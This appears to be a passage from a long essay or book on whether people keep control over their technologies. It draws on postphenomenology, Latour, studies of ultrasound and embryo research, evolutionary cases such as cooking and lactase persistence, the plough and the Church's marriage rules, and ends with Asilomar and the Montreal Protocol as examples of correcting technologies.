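Moses and McCormick used designs on other people. The American philosopher Don Ihde was more interested in what happens to the person using the device. He founded postphenomenology, which studies how particular technologies shape people's experience. His *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990) describes four relations between people and technologies, with examples that Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, supplies:

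- Embodiment: someone perceives the world through a device and stops noticing it, as with a telescope.
- Hermeneutic: someone reads a device to learn about the world, as with a thermometer.
- Alterity: someone treats a device rather like another person, as a child treats a doll.
- Background: a device changes people's surroundings without their attending to it, as a ventilation system does.

Philosophers in this tradition use the word mediation for the way a device shapes what its users perceive, do and value. Ihde thought mediation always takes something away as well as adding something. An astronomer with a telescope sees mountains on the Moon but loses sight of the sky around it. People also find it hardest to judge a device they have stopped noticing, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep full control.

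Ihde, however, called devices multistable, meaning that the same object can serve different purposes and mean different things to different people. A device therefore does not determine its own use. A reader who uses a pencil as a bookmark, for instance, brings her own purpose to it, and this example is consistent with the instrumental view.

### A new actor with a new goal

The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought that devices often change their users' purposes. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he discusses the American argument over whether guns kill people or people kill people. He thought both sides mistakenly treat the person and the gun as already fixed before they come together.

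Suppose an angry man wants to hurt somebody but isn't strong enough, so he picks up a gun. He may do exactly what he intended, using the gun as a tool. Or the gun's function may replace his goal, as people imagine when they say that the gun made him do it. Latour thinks it is more common for the man and the gun to form a new actor, with a goal that neither had before. The man, who had wanted only to injure, now wants to kill. The gun changes too, from a sporting gun in the cupboard to a weapon.

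Psychologists can test whether people's goals really shift like this. In 1967 Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage let students give electric shocks to a person who had just given shocks to them. Those who had received the most shocks, and were presumably angry, gave more in return when a shotgun and a revolver were lying on the table than when the table was empty. Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success, and giving someone an extra electric shock is very different from committing murder.

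Personal accounts differ on whether carrying a gun changes a person. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller recalls carrying an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role. It felt to him like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the memoir of Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx. Canada felt like a superhero, and knew that he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept the gun. Latour's theory fits both accounts, because he says that a gun modifies its holder more or less depending on what else the holder is connected with. But then much of the explanation lies in the army and the South Bronx, and it is hard to say anything general about guns.

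### Never a mere means

In *Morality and Technology* (2002) Latour compares using any technology to taking a detour. People who cannot directly get what they want turn to a technique, and then have to find materials, learn skills and deal with others they had not expected to meet. By the end they want something a little different than they did at the start. They fail to notice because they have "changed the end in changing the means", and because practice makes the whole route feel like one simple act.

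In one of Latour's examples, a council that installs a speed bump thinks it has merely replaced a policeman with concrete, but may end up in a dispute that reaches France's highest administrative court. Latour advises anyone who wants to keep their intentions unchanged to avoid technology altogether. He thinks people do not master their technologies, but he denies just as firmly that technologies master people, which sets him apart from Ellul and Heidegger.

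Taken strictly, the claim applies even to a hammer, and Latour accepts this. He says that with a hammer in his hand he becomes another man, because he can imagine doing things that had not occurred to him before. But people can imagine things without doing them. A carpenter who notices that her hammer could also break a window will usually go on joining boards. Latour is more convincing about long detours, where people have time to forget why they started. A couple may buy an old boat to spend more time together, and five years later one of them may be spending every weekend alone in the boatyard and enjoying it.

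### Frankenstein's fault

Latour's 2012 essay "Love Your Monsters" draws advice for makers from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. In the novel, Victor Frankenstein runs away in horror as soon as his creature comes to life. The creature is gentle at first, and turns to murder only after everyone it meets has rejected it. Latour concludes that Victor's crime was to abandon the creature, not to make it, although people use the name Frankenstein as a warning against making dangerous things. He thinks modern societies treat their technologies much as Victor treated his creature, and that they should look after them as parents look after children, without expecting everything to go as planned.

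Parents have a great deal of influence over a child without full instrumental control. They cannot foresee how the child will turn out, and they generally find that having one has changed what they want. The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether to withdraw a technology, because a decent parent doesn't give up a child, whereas a government should sometimes give up a technology. For example, more patient care from the companies that sold leaded petrol would not have made the lead safe to breathe.

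Later in *Frankenstein*, the creature asks Victor for a mate, and he begins to make one, then tears it apart because he fears that the two will have children. He owes something to both the creature and everyone else, and the advice to love his monster doesn't settle which should come first.

### How a scan changes a pregnancy

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek combined Ihde's and Latour's ideas in a study of obstetric ultrasound, published in 2008 and developed in his book *Moralizing Technology* (2011). An expectant couple may go for a scan mainly to check that all is well and bring home a picture, but Verbeek describes how much more can happen.

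The scan shows the fetus as separate from the woman, whose body appears only as its surroundings. At twelve weeks the fetus is about six centimetres long, but on the screen it can look as large as a newborn baby. Seeing it this way encourages the couple to think of it as a person, and as their child, earlier than they otherwise might. The sonographer also measures the fluid at the back of the fetus's neck. Combined with the woman's age and a blood test, this gives a probability of Down's syndrome, which makes the fetus appear as a possible patient too.

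If the probability is high, the couple have to decide whether to have a further test, such as amniocentesis, which carries a small risk of miscarriage. If that test is positive, they have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Their grandparents could not have made these decisions, because they could not have known until the birth. Couples who refuse the scan are also making a decision that their grandparents never faced.

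Finally, Verbeek argues that technologies change the standards by which people decide. Once a scan gives parents the choice to prevent the birth of a child with a disability, other people may hold them responsible for not having done so. What used to be a misfortune, or simply the child they had, begins to look like something they chose. This can push parents toward abortion, but seeing the fetus on the screen may also make them feel attached to it and make abortion harder to contemplate.

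Offering a test can have large effects, as it did in Denmark. In 2004 the Danish health authorities recommended offering all pregnant women screening that combined ultrasound with a blood test. The number of babies born with Down's syndrome fell from between 55 and 65 a year to 31 in 2005 and 32 in 2006. But this is weak evidence for Verbeek's last step, because many Danish parents may always have wished to avoid having a child with Down's syndrome and only then gained the means. In that case, the screening served a purpose they already had. Showing that the standards themselves changed would require evidence that, for example, parents who refuse screening are now blamed more than they used to be.

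### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

In "Ethics from Within" (2019), Olya Kudina and Verbeek looked for changes in standards as they happened. They examined online discussions of Google Glass, a small computer with a camera and a display, worn like spectacles. Google sold it to volunteers from 2013 and stopped selling that version in January 2015. Kudina and Verbeek found that people worked out new meanings of privacy as they argued about the device. They hoped that studying such arguments would ease Collingridge's dilemma, because researchers could see values begin to shift before the technology had spread.

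An earlier example dates from 1890, when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained about "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" in the most influential American article on the right to privacy. Until cameras became quick and portable, people in the street did not have to distinguish between a stranger who looked at them and one who kept a picture.

It is debatable whether the value changed in either case or whether people applied an old value to a new device. Someone who dislikes neighbours reading her letters and strangers filming her lunch may have one concern or two, depending on how broadly we define a concern. The purpose of a road network raised the same difficulty in the first section. Also, people who comment on videos are not a representative sample.

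People could still judge the device. In March 2013, before Google Glass was on general sale, a Seattle bar announced that it would not let customers wear it. But that resistance may not have lasted, because Meta has since sold millions of pairs of glasses with cameras.

### Knowledge and social order

By the time Verbeek's couple encounter the device, a health service has already decided to offer it and doctors have already learned to interpret it. Sheila Jasanoff, an American scholar of science and law, studies how such arrangements come about, a process she calls co-production. In *States of Knowledge* (2004), she argues that people's ways of knowing the world and of organising their life in it come into being together, so scientists do not first establish the facts and then hand them to a government, nor do governments simply decide what the facts are.

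One of the cases she examines in *Designs on Nature* (2005) is the human embryo. By the 1980s, doctors could fertilise eggs in a laboratory, and governments had to decide what researchers could do with the embryos. In Britain, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing research up to fourteen days after fertilisation, which is roughly when the first trace of the future spine appears. Parliament adopted this limit in 1990 and set up an authority to license the work. In the same year, Germany passed a law protecting the embryo from fertilisation onwards.

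Jasanoff compared embryo research in Britain and Germany, where embryologists agreed about what happens on the fourteenth day of development. In Britain, that day became a boundary between two kinds of thing, and a system of licences and inspectors that the public trusted grew up around it. It did not become a boundary in Germany, where memories of Nazi medicine strongly influenced the debate. The comparison is evidence against technological determinism, because the same technique went with different social orders. It is also a problem for the view that people fully control technology as an instrument, since the officials who judge embryo research use categories that the research helped to produce. Those officials can still judge the research, however, and the British limit did restrict it.

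### Does influence put a value in the thing?

Joseph Pitt, an American philosopher, thinks it is confused to talk of values in artefacts. As Miller reconstructs his argument, if an artefact contained a value in any interesting sense, people could find the value by examining the artefact, but they can't. Pitt imagines the blueprint of one of Moses's overpasses and asks somebody to point to the racism. The drawing gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in it marks either number as a value.

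Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would contain. The football stadium at Virginia Tech, his own university, stands for prestige to its president and a possible career to the players. Engineers do weigh safety against expense when they design things, but Pitt says every human decision involves such weighing, so it isn't special to technology. He suspects that people who blame a machine are looking for an excuse.

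Miller rejects both premises. A value might be present even though most people cannot see it, and those who look into the reasons for a design can often find it. Someone who wonders why a park bench has high bars between the seats will soon work out that they stop homeless people from lying down. Under the test he proposes, an artefact embodies a value if it performs a function that involves the value, needs certain physical features to perform it well, and has no other reasonable justification for those features. He also argues that the point is not trivial, because artefacts last. Most decisions stop having an effect when people change their minds, but a subway built without lifts still shuts out people in wheelchairs a century later.

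Miller observes that people can also use the idea that technology is neutral as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, defended himself at Nuremberg as a man concerned only with technical matters.

Miller assumes for the sake of argument that the story of Moses's bridges is true. His test gives an unclear result when we apply it to the evidence. Low bridges were cheaper, and they were normal on roads that did not admit buses, so most of their lowness had another reasonable justification. Only the extra twenty to forty centimetres that Campanella measured might be evidence of racism, and cost may explain those as well.

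Miller's test also separates influence from value. Every feature of an ultrasound scanner has a medical justification, so by this test the scanner embodies a concern for health. It does not embody the blame that parents may face for refusing a scan, even though that blame may influence them a great deal. Similarly, rivers and mountains have influenced where people live more than most machines have, but nobody thinks they embody values. Moses's bridges, by contrast, might embody contempt for the poor even if they never turned back a bus.

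Pitt could therefore be right about values without showing that people have full instrumental control. The argument against such control requires only that people's purposes change when they take up a technology, and that could be true even if all the values involved exist only in people's minds. Miller being right would not show that anyone had lost control either, since the bars on the bench do exactly what the city wanted.

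### Was there ever a user without tools?

All of these accounts, except perhaps Latour's, describe a person who has purposes and then meets a device. Stiegler rejected that picture and held that humans and tools arose together. In the first volume of *Technics and Time* (1994), he relied for evidence on the French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who had argued from fossil evidence in *Gesture and Speech* (1964–65).

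Many scholars had assumed that intelligence came before tools, so they expected the earliest human ancestors to have large brains. In 1959 Mary Leakey found the skull of a small-brained creature lying among stone tools at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. Leroi-Gourhan concluded that walking upright came first. In his account, it freed the hands to use tools, the hands relieved the mouth of much of its work and so made speech possible, and the brain grew afterwards. Engels had guessed something similar in 1876, with far less evidence. Anthropologists now generally credit the Olduvai tools to a different species with a somewhat larger brain, but Pavanini mentions worked stones from Kenya that are older than any known member of our genus.

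Stiegler added that tools are a form of memory. A chipped flint preserves something of how its maker worked, so children inherit experience from objects as well as traits from their parents. Over many generations, people who were good at learning from objects did better, so the objects helped to form the species. He also called technology a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both remedy and poison, because the same tool may give people an ability and later deprive them of it. Theuth uses the word for writing in the *Phaedrus*.

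The fossils are evidence about a species over millions of years, so we still need studies like Verbeek's to learn whether a particular tool will change what a particular person wants.

Pavanini accepts Stiegler's thesis that technology made us human, and uses it to criticize Verbeek. Postphenomenologists say that people and technologies constitute each other. But when Verbeek wrote about antidepressants, pacemakers and brain implants, he said that technology had begun to merge with what used to be "exclusively human". He called this a cyborg relation, in which we can no longer tell the human part from the technological part. Pavanini replies that if technology made us human, there was never anything exclusively human for it to merge with. He also asks how an antidepressant differs in this respect from a traditional herbal infusion, or an implant from a set of dentures.

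Pavanini finds the same mistake in Ihde, who imagined people living without technology in a kind of garden and eating foods such as fish and nuts. He questions how they could have caught the fish without technology.

Verbeek does seem to have contradicted himself, but this does little to weaken his argument. To describe how a scan changes a couple, he only needs to compare them with the same couple before the scan, not with people who have never used a tool. Cars, books and photographs had already shaped their lives and expectations, but the scan could still change what they wanted. Pavanini thinks that people feel diminished by AI only because they imagine that their intelligence was ever independent of technology. That may console them, but if human beings have always been cyborgs, that fact cannot help anyone decide whether a new device is useful like a hammer or harmful like leaded petrol.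 Pavanini agrees that people still have to settle that case by case.

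## Evidence from evolution and history that tools and rules remade people, 1999–2022

Stiegler's claim that tools helped to form the human species is hard to test as a whole, but researchers have looked for ways that particular tools or rules changed the bodies, skills and values of the people who lived with them. Biologists study the oldest cases and have the most exact theory.

### Organisms that alter their own surroundings

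When a beaver dams a stream, its offspring grow up in the resulting pond. Swimming well helps them more there than it would in a shallow stream, so the dam affects which beavers leave descendants. The Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee named this process niche construction in the late 1980s. *Lifespan Development Seen through Niche Construction Theory* quotes his and his colleagues' definition, in which organisms "modify their own and/or each others' niches" through their metabolism, activities and choices. Each generation inherits altered surroundings as well as genes, and those surroundings affect which of its members survive and reproduce.

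Biologists disagree about how new the idea of niche construction is. Odling-Smee and his co-authors say in their book that it "requires a reformulation of evolutionary theory". Manning and Godfray (2004), reviewing the book in *Niche Markets*, call this a bold claim. Other critics say that older ideas, such as coevolution and arms races between species, already cover niche construction. But *Through Time and Across Traits* points out that both sides accept the basic loop, in which a species' past activity partly determines how selection acts on it.

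People alter their surroundings mostly through culture. According to *An introduction to niche construction theory*, mathematical models show that cultural practices can change the selection of human genes as powerfully as habits that evolved biologically. Surroundings can also change people without any selection. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* distinguishes the niche that affects which types leave more descendants from the niche that shapes individuals as they grow up. The first kind takes many generations to change people, while the second, which includes schools, can change them in a year.

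### Cooking and the date of fire

The British primatologist Richard Wrangham and his colleagues proposed in 1999 that cooking shaped the human body. As *The discovery of fire by humans* explains the hypothesis, human ancestors in open country could not survive all year on the fruit and leaves that feed forest apes. They needed meat and starchy roots, which are hard to digest raw. Cooking made these foods much easier to digest, so they no longer needed such large teeth and guts, and the energy saved could support a larger brain. Wrangham thinks this happened with *Homo erectus*, whose teeth were sometimes as small, relative to body size, as those of modern people.

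The hypothesis needs *Homo erectus* to have controlled fire, and the evidence gets younger as it gets more direct:

| Evidence | Approximate age in years |
|---|---|
| Smaller teeth in *Homo erectus* | 1.7 to 1.9 million |
| Burnt bones and plant ash in South African caves | 1 million |
| Regular use of fire in the Levant and Europe | 400,000 |
| Hearths | 300,000 |
| Direct traces of people eating cooked food | 50,000 |

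Early cooks may have left no trace, because ash blows away. *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet* looks instead at genes that seem to have adapted to cooked food. All the changes in these genes came before the ancestors of modern humans and Neanderthals separated, which was between 275,000 and 765,000 years ago. That makes cooking older than the hearths, but it does not show that cooking began with the first *Homo erectus*. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* argues that the brain began to grow before the earliest evidence that people controlled fire.

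Two papers from 2025 offer other explanations. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* cites findings that making a fire sometimes uses more energy than cooking gains, and suggests that people first used fire to preserve and guard meat. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* considers Wrangham's early date unlikely and says that pounding, cutting and fermenting food could explain the same changes in the body.

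If the second of these is right, tools still changed human bodies, but the tools were stone ones. The evidence about cause remains weak because it consists mostly of matching the dates of objects and habits over hundreds of thousands of years, and only the objects survive.

People now depend on cooking. In a 1999 survey of Germans on long-term raw food diets, Corinna Koebnick and colleagues found that about 30% of the women under 45 had partly or completely stopped menstruating. Humans as a species have lost much of their ability to give up cooking.

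### Milk and a dominant gene

Milk is a better-documented case. It contains lactose, a sugar the body can absorb only after the enzyme lactase has split it. Babies make lactase, but about two-thirds of people largely stop making it after weaning. If they then drink a lot of milk, gut bacteria ferment the lactose, which can cause pain, bloating and diarrhoea. The rest keep making lactase as adults, a trait called lactase persistence. In Europeans it comes mainly from a single genetic variant. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)* explains that the variant is dominant, so one copy from either parent is enough.

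Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, give evidence that the variant spread recently and fast. It was very rare or absent among the early central European farmers whose DNA researchers have tested. Itan, Powell and colleagues also think it unlikely that the variant would help anyone without fresh milk. So people took up dairying first, and dairying then changed who left the most descendants.

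A short calculation shows how this works. Let p be the variant's share of all the copies of the gene in a population, and let q = 1 − p be the share of the ordinary version. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a fraction q² of children get two ordinary copies, and the other 1 − q² carry the variant. Suppose that carriers leave 1 + s children for every child that other people leave. The variant's share in the next generation is then

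p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + s(1 − q²))

The top line counts the copies of the variant, all of which are in carriers. The bottom line is the average number of children per person on the same scale.

If p is 0.10 and s is 0.05, then q² is 0.81, and 19% of people can digest milk as adults. In the next generation, p is 0.105/1.0095, or about 0.104. Nobody would notice such a small change, but after about 64 generations, or roughly 1,800 years, p reaches 0.5 and 75% of people can digest milk. Researchers have measured 71% to 80% in modern Germany and Austria. If nobody drinks fresh milk, s is near zero, and p changes only by chance. An advantage of 5% is large, but *The Importance of Lactose in the Human Diet* reports estimates that the trait raised survival to reproductive age by 5% to 10%.

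Famine and disease may explain such an advantage better than milk's value as food. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022), by the chemist Richard Evershed and a large team, collected results from about 7,000 traces of fat left in pottery, from more than 550 sites and covering 9,000 years. Europeans had used milk widely since the first farmers, long before the variant became common. The team also compared models of how the variant spread. Swings in population and the density of settlement, which the team treated as signs of famine and disease, explained the spread better than the amount of milk people used did.

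Evershed and colleagues therefore propose that people without the variant drank milk anyway. In ordinary years it gave them a stomach ache at worst. In a famine or an epidemic, diarrhoea could kill people who were already weak, and according to the University of Bristol, where Evershed works, people without the variant would then have been more likely to die before or during their reproductive years. In that case, s may have been close to zero for many generations and very high in a few, rather than a steady 0.05, and this could have changed p by about as much.

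Their measures of famine and disease are indirect, and there are rival explanations. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* finds that genes connected with vitamin D were under selection in the same period, and suggests that people needed milk for its calcium. Wells, Pomeroy and Stock (2021), in *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, say it is still unclear why lactase persistence spread so rapidly. All of them agree that dairying was necessary for the spread. Dairying changed European bodies within about 7,000 years, and the evidence for cause and effect is much stronger than for cooking.

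Dairying has not had this effect everywhere. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, mentions the Mongolian steppe, where milk drinking is widespread although lactose tolerance has never been common. Part of the reason may be that herders can adapt the milk by fermenting it into yoghurt or turning it into cheese, which removes much of the lactose, according to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*.

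### What reading does to the brain

Writing is too recent for people to have evolved a part of the brain for it, so readers must use parts that evolved for something else. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 adults from Portugal and Brazil to see how learning to read affects those parts. Ten could not read, 22 had missed school but learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children. In the scanner they listened to speech and looked at sentences, strings of letters, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards.

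The largest difference was in a small area low on the left side of the brain. The better people read, the more strongly this area responded to strings of letters, and reading skill accounted for 46.5% of the variation in response between people. Reading also affected hearing. A region that handles speech sounds responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in good readers as in people who could not read.

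Almost all these differences also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults. This suggests that reading itself caused them, rather than something else taught in school. Most earlier studies could not separate the two, because they compared people who had gone to school with people who had not. The finding also shows that the brain can change in this way long after childhood.

In the area that responds to letters, faces produced a weaker response in readers than in non-readers of similar social background. Elsewhere, the strongest responses to faces did not weaken, but they spread less into the surrounding cortex. Dehaene and colleagues called this competition between letters and faces modest, and found it mainly in people who had learned to read as children. They raised the possibility that good readers recognise faces less well, but did not test it.

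The study's main weaknesses are that it had only ten non-readers and scanned nobody both before and after learning to read. The groups also differed in other ways, and some differences in their responses to faces and houses were linked to whether people lived in the city or the country. A stronger brain response also does not necessarily mean greater skill. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that learning to read changes how the brain handles language within a person's lifetime. The study did not test King Thamus's prediction that writing would weaken people's memory.

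### The plough and women's work

The Danish economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that the plough had changed what people think women should do. Using a hoe doesn't take great strength, and a woman can put it down to look after a child. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, either to pull the plough or to control the animal pulling it, and it leaves less weeding, which was usually women's work. So where people ploughed, men tended to work in the fields and women at home. Boserup argued that people came to see this arrangement as natural, and still did after most of them had left farming.

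In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested her idea with an anthropological database that records whether each of 1,265 ethnic groups used the plough before it industrialised. They matched the database to a map of the languages people speak today to estimate the share of each country's population whose ancestors had used the plough.

In a comparison of 165 countries that allowed for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies, the estimated share of women in the labour force was about 12 percentage points lower where everyone had plough-using ancestors than where nobody did. The average share across countries was 51%. Women in plough countries also owned fewer firms and held fewer seats in parliament. The plough accounted for only about 6% of the variation between countries in women's employment.

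People who already wanted women to stay at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To account for this, Alesina and colleagues predicted plough use solely from whether the land suited crops that benefit greatly from ploughing (wheat, barley and rye) or crops that benefit much less (sorghum and millet). Soil and climate determine this suitability, and presumably do not depend on anyone's opinion of women. The results were similar. The pattern also held among the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who grew up under the same laws as their neighbours, which suggests that it persists partly because families pass on beliefs.

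Comparisons within countries gave weaker results. In an international survey, the plough's connection with women's employment disappeared when the economists compared districts of the same country, although its connection with attitudes remained. Census records from eight countries, which gave each woman's ethnic group, showed an average gap of about 4 points, but no clear gap in Mongolia or the Philippines. The database also lacks adoption dates for most groups. So there is reasonable evidence that the plough changed values, possibly over centuries or millennia, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a summary of their paper, the economists warn against concluding that only history matters.

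### The Church and cousin marriage

People can also change one another through rules. In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad, Henrich and colleagues (2019) argue that the medieval Western Church did this by accident. Around 500, this Church, which later became the Roman Catholic Church, began to forbid marriages between relatives, and early in the second millennium it extended the ban to sixth cousins. It also opposed polygamy, arranged marriage and legal adoption. Clans need these practices to hold together and find heirs, and by 1500 much of Europe consisted of small households with weak ties to their wider families. The researchers think that people who could no longer rely on a clan became more individualistic, less obedient and more trusting of strangers.

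They compared the number of centuries that each population had spent under the Church with 24 measures of psychology and behaviour. Most came from surveys and laboratory games, but one was the number of parking tickets that diplomats at the United Nations left unpaid in New York when immunity protected them from the fines. They made the comparison in three ways:

- Between countries, another 500 years under the Western Church went with a shift of 0.8 to 1.15 standard deviations in four of the measures, including trust in strangers. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much a group varies, and a shift of one is large.)
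- Between 440 regions of Europe, comparing only people in the same country, another 1,000 years went with a shift of only about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.
- Among the children of immigrants to Europe, another 1,000 years in the mother's country of origin went with a shift of 0.16 to 0.29.

In Italian provinces where cousin marriage was twice as common, people donated about 8 fewer bags of blood per 1,000 residents (the average was 28). The links with psychology were much weaker for the Eastern Church, which banned fewer marriages and enforced its bans less.

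The drop between the first comparison and the second is a reason for caution. Countries that spent a long time under the Western Church have much else in common, and some of that probably inflates the first figure. The Church may also have found its rules easiest to enforce where clans were already weak. Schulz and colleagues tested many alternative explanations and found little support for them, but they concede that, without a natural experiment, "it is difficult to establish unassailable causal links". The case for cause and effect is weaker here than for the plough, because they have no equivalent of soil suitability to separate the effect of the rules from the traits of the people who adopted them.

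If this account is right, the Church had a good deal of control over marriage but none over the psychological effects of its rules. The bishops wanted to prevent incest, but they would also have produced people who trust strangers and think for themselves, a result they did not intend and some might have regretted.

### Centuries and decades

These cases support the idea that people and their creations form each other, but it is less clear that this threatens anyone's control. An early farmer who milked a cow got the milk she wanted, knew roughly what it would do to her stomach, and could slaughter the cow if she changed her mind. She met the four conditions about as well as the carpenter with her hammer. In the worked example, the variant's share rose by 0.4 percentage points in a generation, which took nothing away from her. Nobody controlled, or tried to control, what dairying did to Europeans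 over the next several thousand years.

A defender of the instrumental view can therefore accept the findings about milk and even the hypothesis about cooking. Controlling a tool does not normally include controlling how it will affect one's distant descendants. If it did, no tool could meet the condition of foreseeable effects, and we could learn nothing about a particular tool from its failure to meet it.

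The studies of values are harder to dismiss, because they do not show how fast the values changed. Within European countries, the Church's apparent influence averages between 0.01 and 0.02 standard deviations a century. If it built up evenly, the change would have been too small to notice in a lifetime, but most of it may have come in the two or three generations after a diocese began to enforce the ban. The plough study does not show the pace of change either. A maker needs to know what an invention will do to people in its first thirty years, which cannot be worked out from an average over a thousand years.

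Slow influences could also shape the people who make rules. An American official writing rules on women's employment in 1950 may have held values that the plough had helped to form, much as Hayek said that planners reason with minds their civilisation has shaped. But such values can change. The share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25% in 1950 to 46% in 1970. This rise was larger than the whole estimated effect of the plough, and it happened in a country where most people's ancestors had used one. Alesina and colleagues cite other economists who attribute such changes partly to medical improvements and new technology. If that is correct, inventions can change what people want well within their makers' careers.

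Of the main studies, only the one on literacy shows a change that happens entirely within one lifetime, and that change mostly gave people new abilities. But new abilities can also disrupt a plan. For example, if a government teaches its subjects to read so that they can follow written orders, they will soon be able to read its opponents' pamphlets too.

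## Attempts to steer technologies since 1975

When a government teaches its subjects to read, it may lose some control over them, and they gain some control over it. They can read a law, compare it with its results and petition to change it. Reading has shaped these people, and they use it to judge their institutions. Defenders of human control can base their best objection on cases like this.

### The upbringing objection

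Perhaps a society can govern the technologies that have formed it, just as a person formed by others can govern herself. Parents and teachers give a child her language, her manners and much of her conscience before she can assess any of them. As an adult, she can still usually govern her own conduct. She can keep a promise, give up smoking, or decide that her parents were wrong about God.

People who raise this objection can accept that nobody has full instrumental control of a technology that a whole society has adopted. They deny that this matters much, because no adult has that kind of control over her own life either. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who can never reach a dock and have to rebuild their ship at sea, replacing any plank while they stand on the others.

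The comparison with upbringing has weak points. Most parents want their child to eventually manage without them, whereas a company that sells phones wants its customers to keep needing one. An adult can make up her mind in an evening, but a society has to get millions of people to agree. Some upbringings also leave people unable to judge how they were raised, as when a closed sect hides from its children that anyone lives differently. So the objection shows that people can govern what has formed them, but we still have to find out whether a particular society governs a particular technology.

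### Corrective control

The objection supports corrective control, in which people observe a technology's effects and adjust it. The effects don't have to be foreseeable, since people learn them by looking. The purpose can also change, as long as people can notice the change and decide whether they want it. But corrective control still requires a controller who can judge, and the power to limit or withdraw the technology without intolerable losses. The correction must also come in time. Governments banned leaded petrol only after two generations of children had breathed the lead.

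In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) propose a definition that suits this kind of control. To be in control is to be able to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not have come about anyway, as a sunrise would. This does not require mastery of every part. A lorry driver can aim to deliver his parcels on time even though he did not design the brakes and can only check that they work. His employer cannot press the pedals for him, but steers him with routes and bonuses.

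They list several things that control does need. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later, and must keep sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Control also requires enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A heating system that is too weak for a blizzard does not control a room's temperature, and neither does one that reads the thermometer once a year. Part of a democracy's capacity is its ability to correct its own mistakes, which suffers if elections are too far apart. Finally, the goals of the various parts must not conflict too badly.

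Chin and colleagues grant that people's goals rest on beliefs and values that they may never have consciously chosen, so by their definition people can be in control even if technologies have formed them. But the definition has trouble with the bottle-factory owner who came to judge his factory by its output alone, because he sets a goal and achieves it. Chin and colleagues count drifting goals as one way to lose control, so they could reply that his new goal no longer serves his higher goal of making money. That reply fails if he has stopped caring about money, because he then meets their definition of control.

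### Asilomar, 1975

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium might pick up genes from a virus that causes tumours. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause.

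They decided to resume most of the work under conditions, which the organisers set out in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The participants matched four levels of containment to their best guesses at the risks. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and filtered or burned the exhaust air. For riskier experiments, they also had to use bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The participants postponed a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. They wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and asked for yearly meetings to revise them.

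The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) modeled its own guidelines on these, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* (2018). The NIH issued its guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than feared.

Most of the people who decided were scientists who wanted to do the research. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. In a few places, other citizens took part in decisions later. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed them. The panel let them go ahead with some extra precautions.

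Of the four conditions, the power to withdraw clearly held. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public grants, and nobody was yet selling a product. The participants admitted that they could not foresee the effects. The purpose and the controllers had not changed, but the technique was only about two years old and had had little time to change them. By late 1982 diabetics were buying insulin made by bacteria with a human gene, and a pause would have been far more expensive. Asilomar therefore shows that people can act in the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, before they know what the harm will be. Nobody can say whether the precautions prevented an accident, because the harms the committee feared have never occurred, even under looser rules.

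### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a harder test, because refrigerators and air conditioners throughout the rich world already contained them when governments agreed to limit them. CFCs were cheap and not poisonous, and manufacturers also used them in aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light.

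American companies and regulators took CFCs out of most aerosols within four years. But nobody foresaw the ozone hole over Antarctica. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) recounts that several research stations there recorded a fall in ozone of about 20% in 1981. None published the result that year or asked the others if they had seen it too. The scientists who advised governments were not following Antarctic reports closely, because they did not expect a hole there. British researchers raised the alarm in May 1985.

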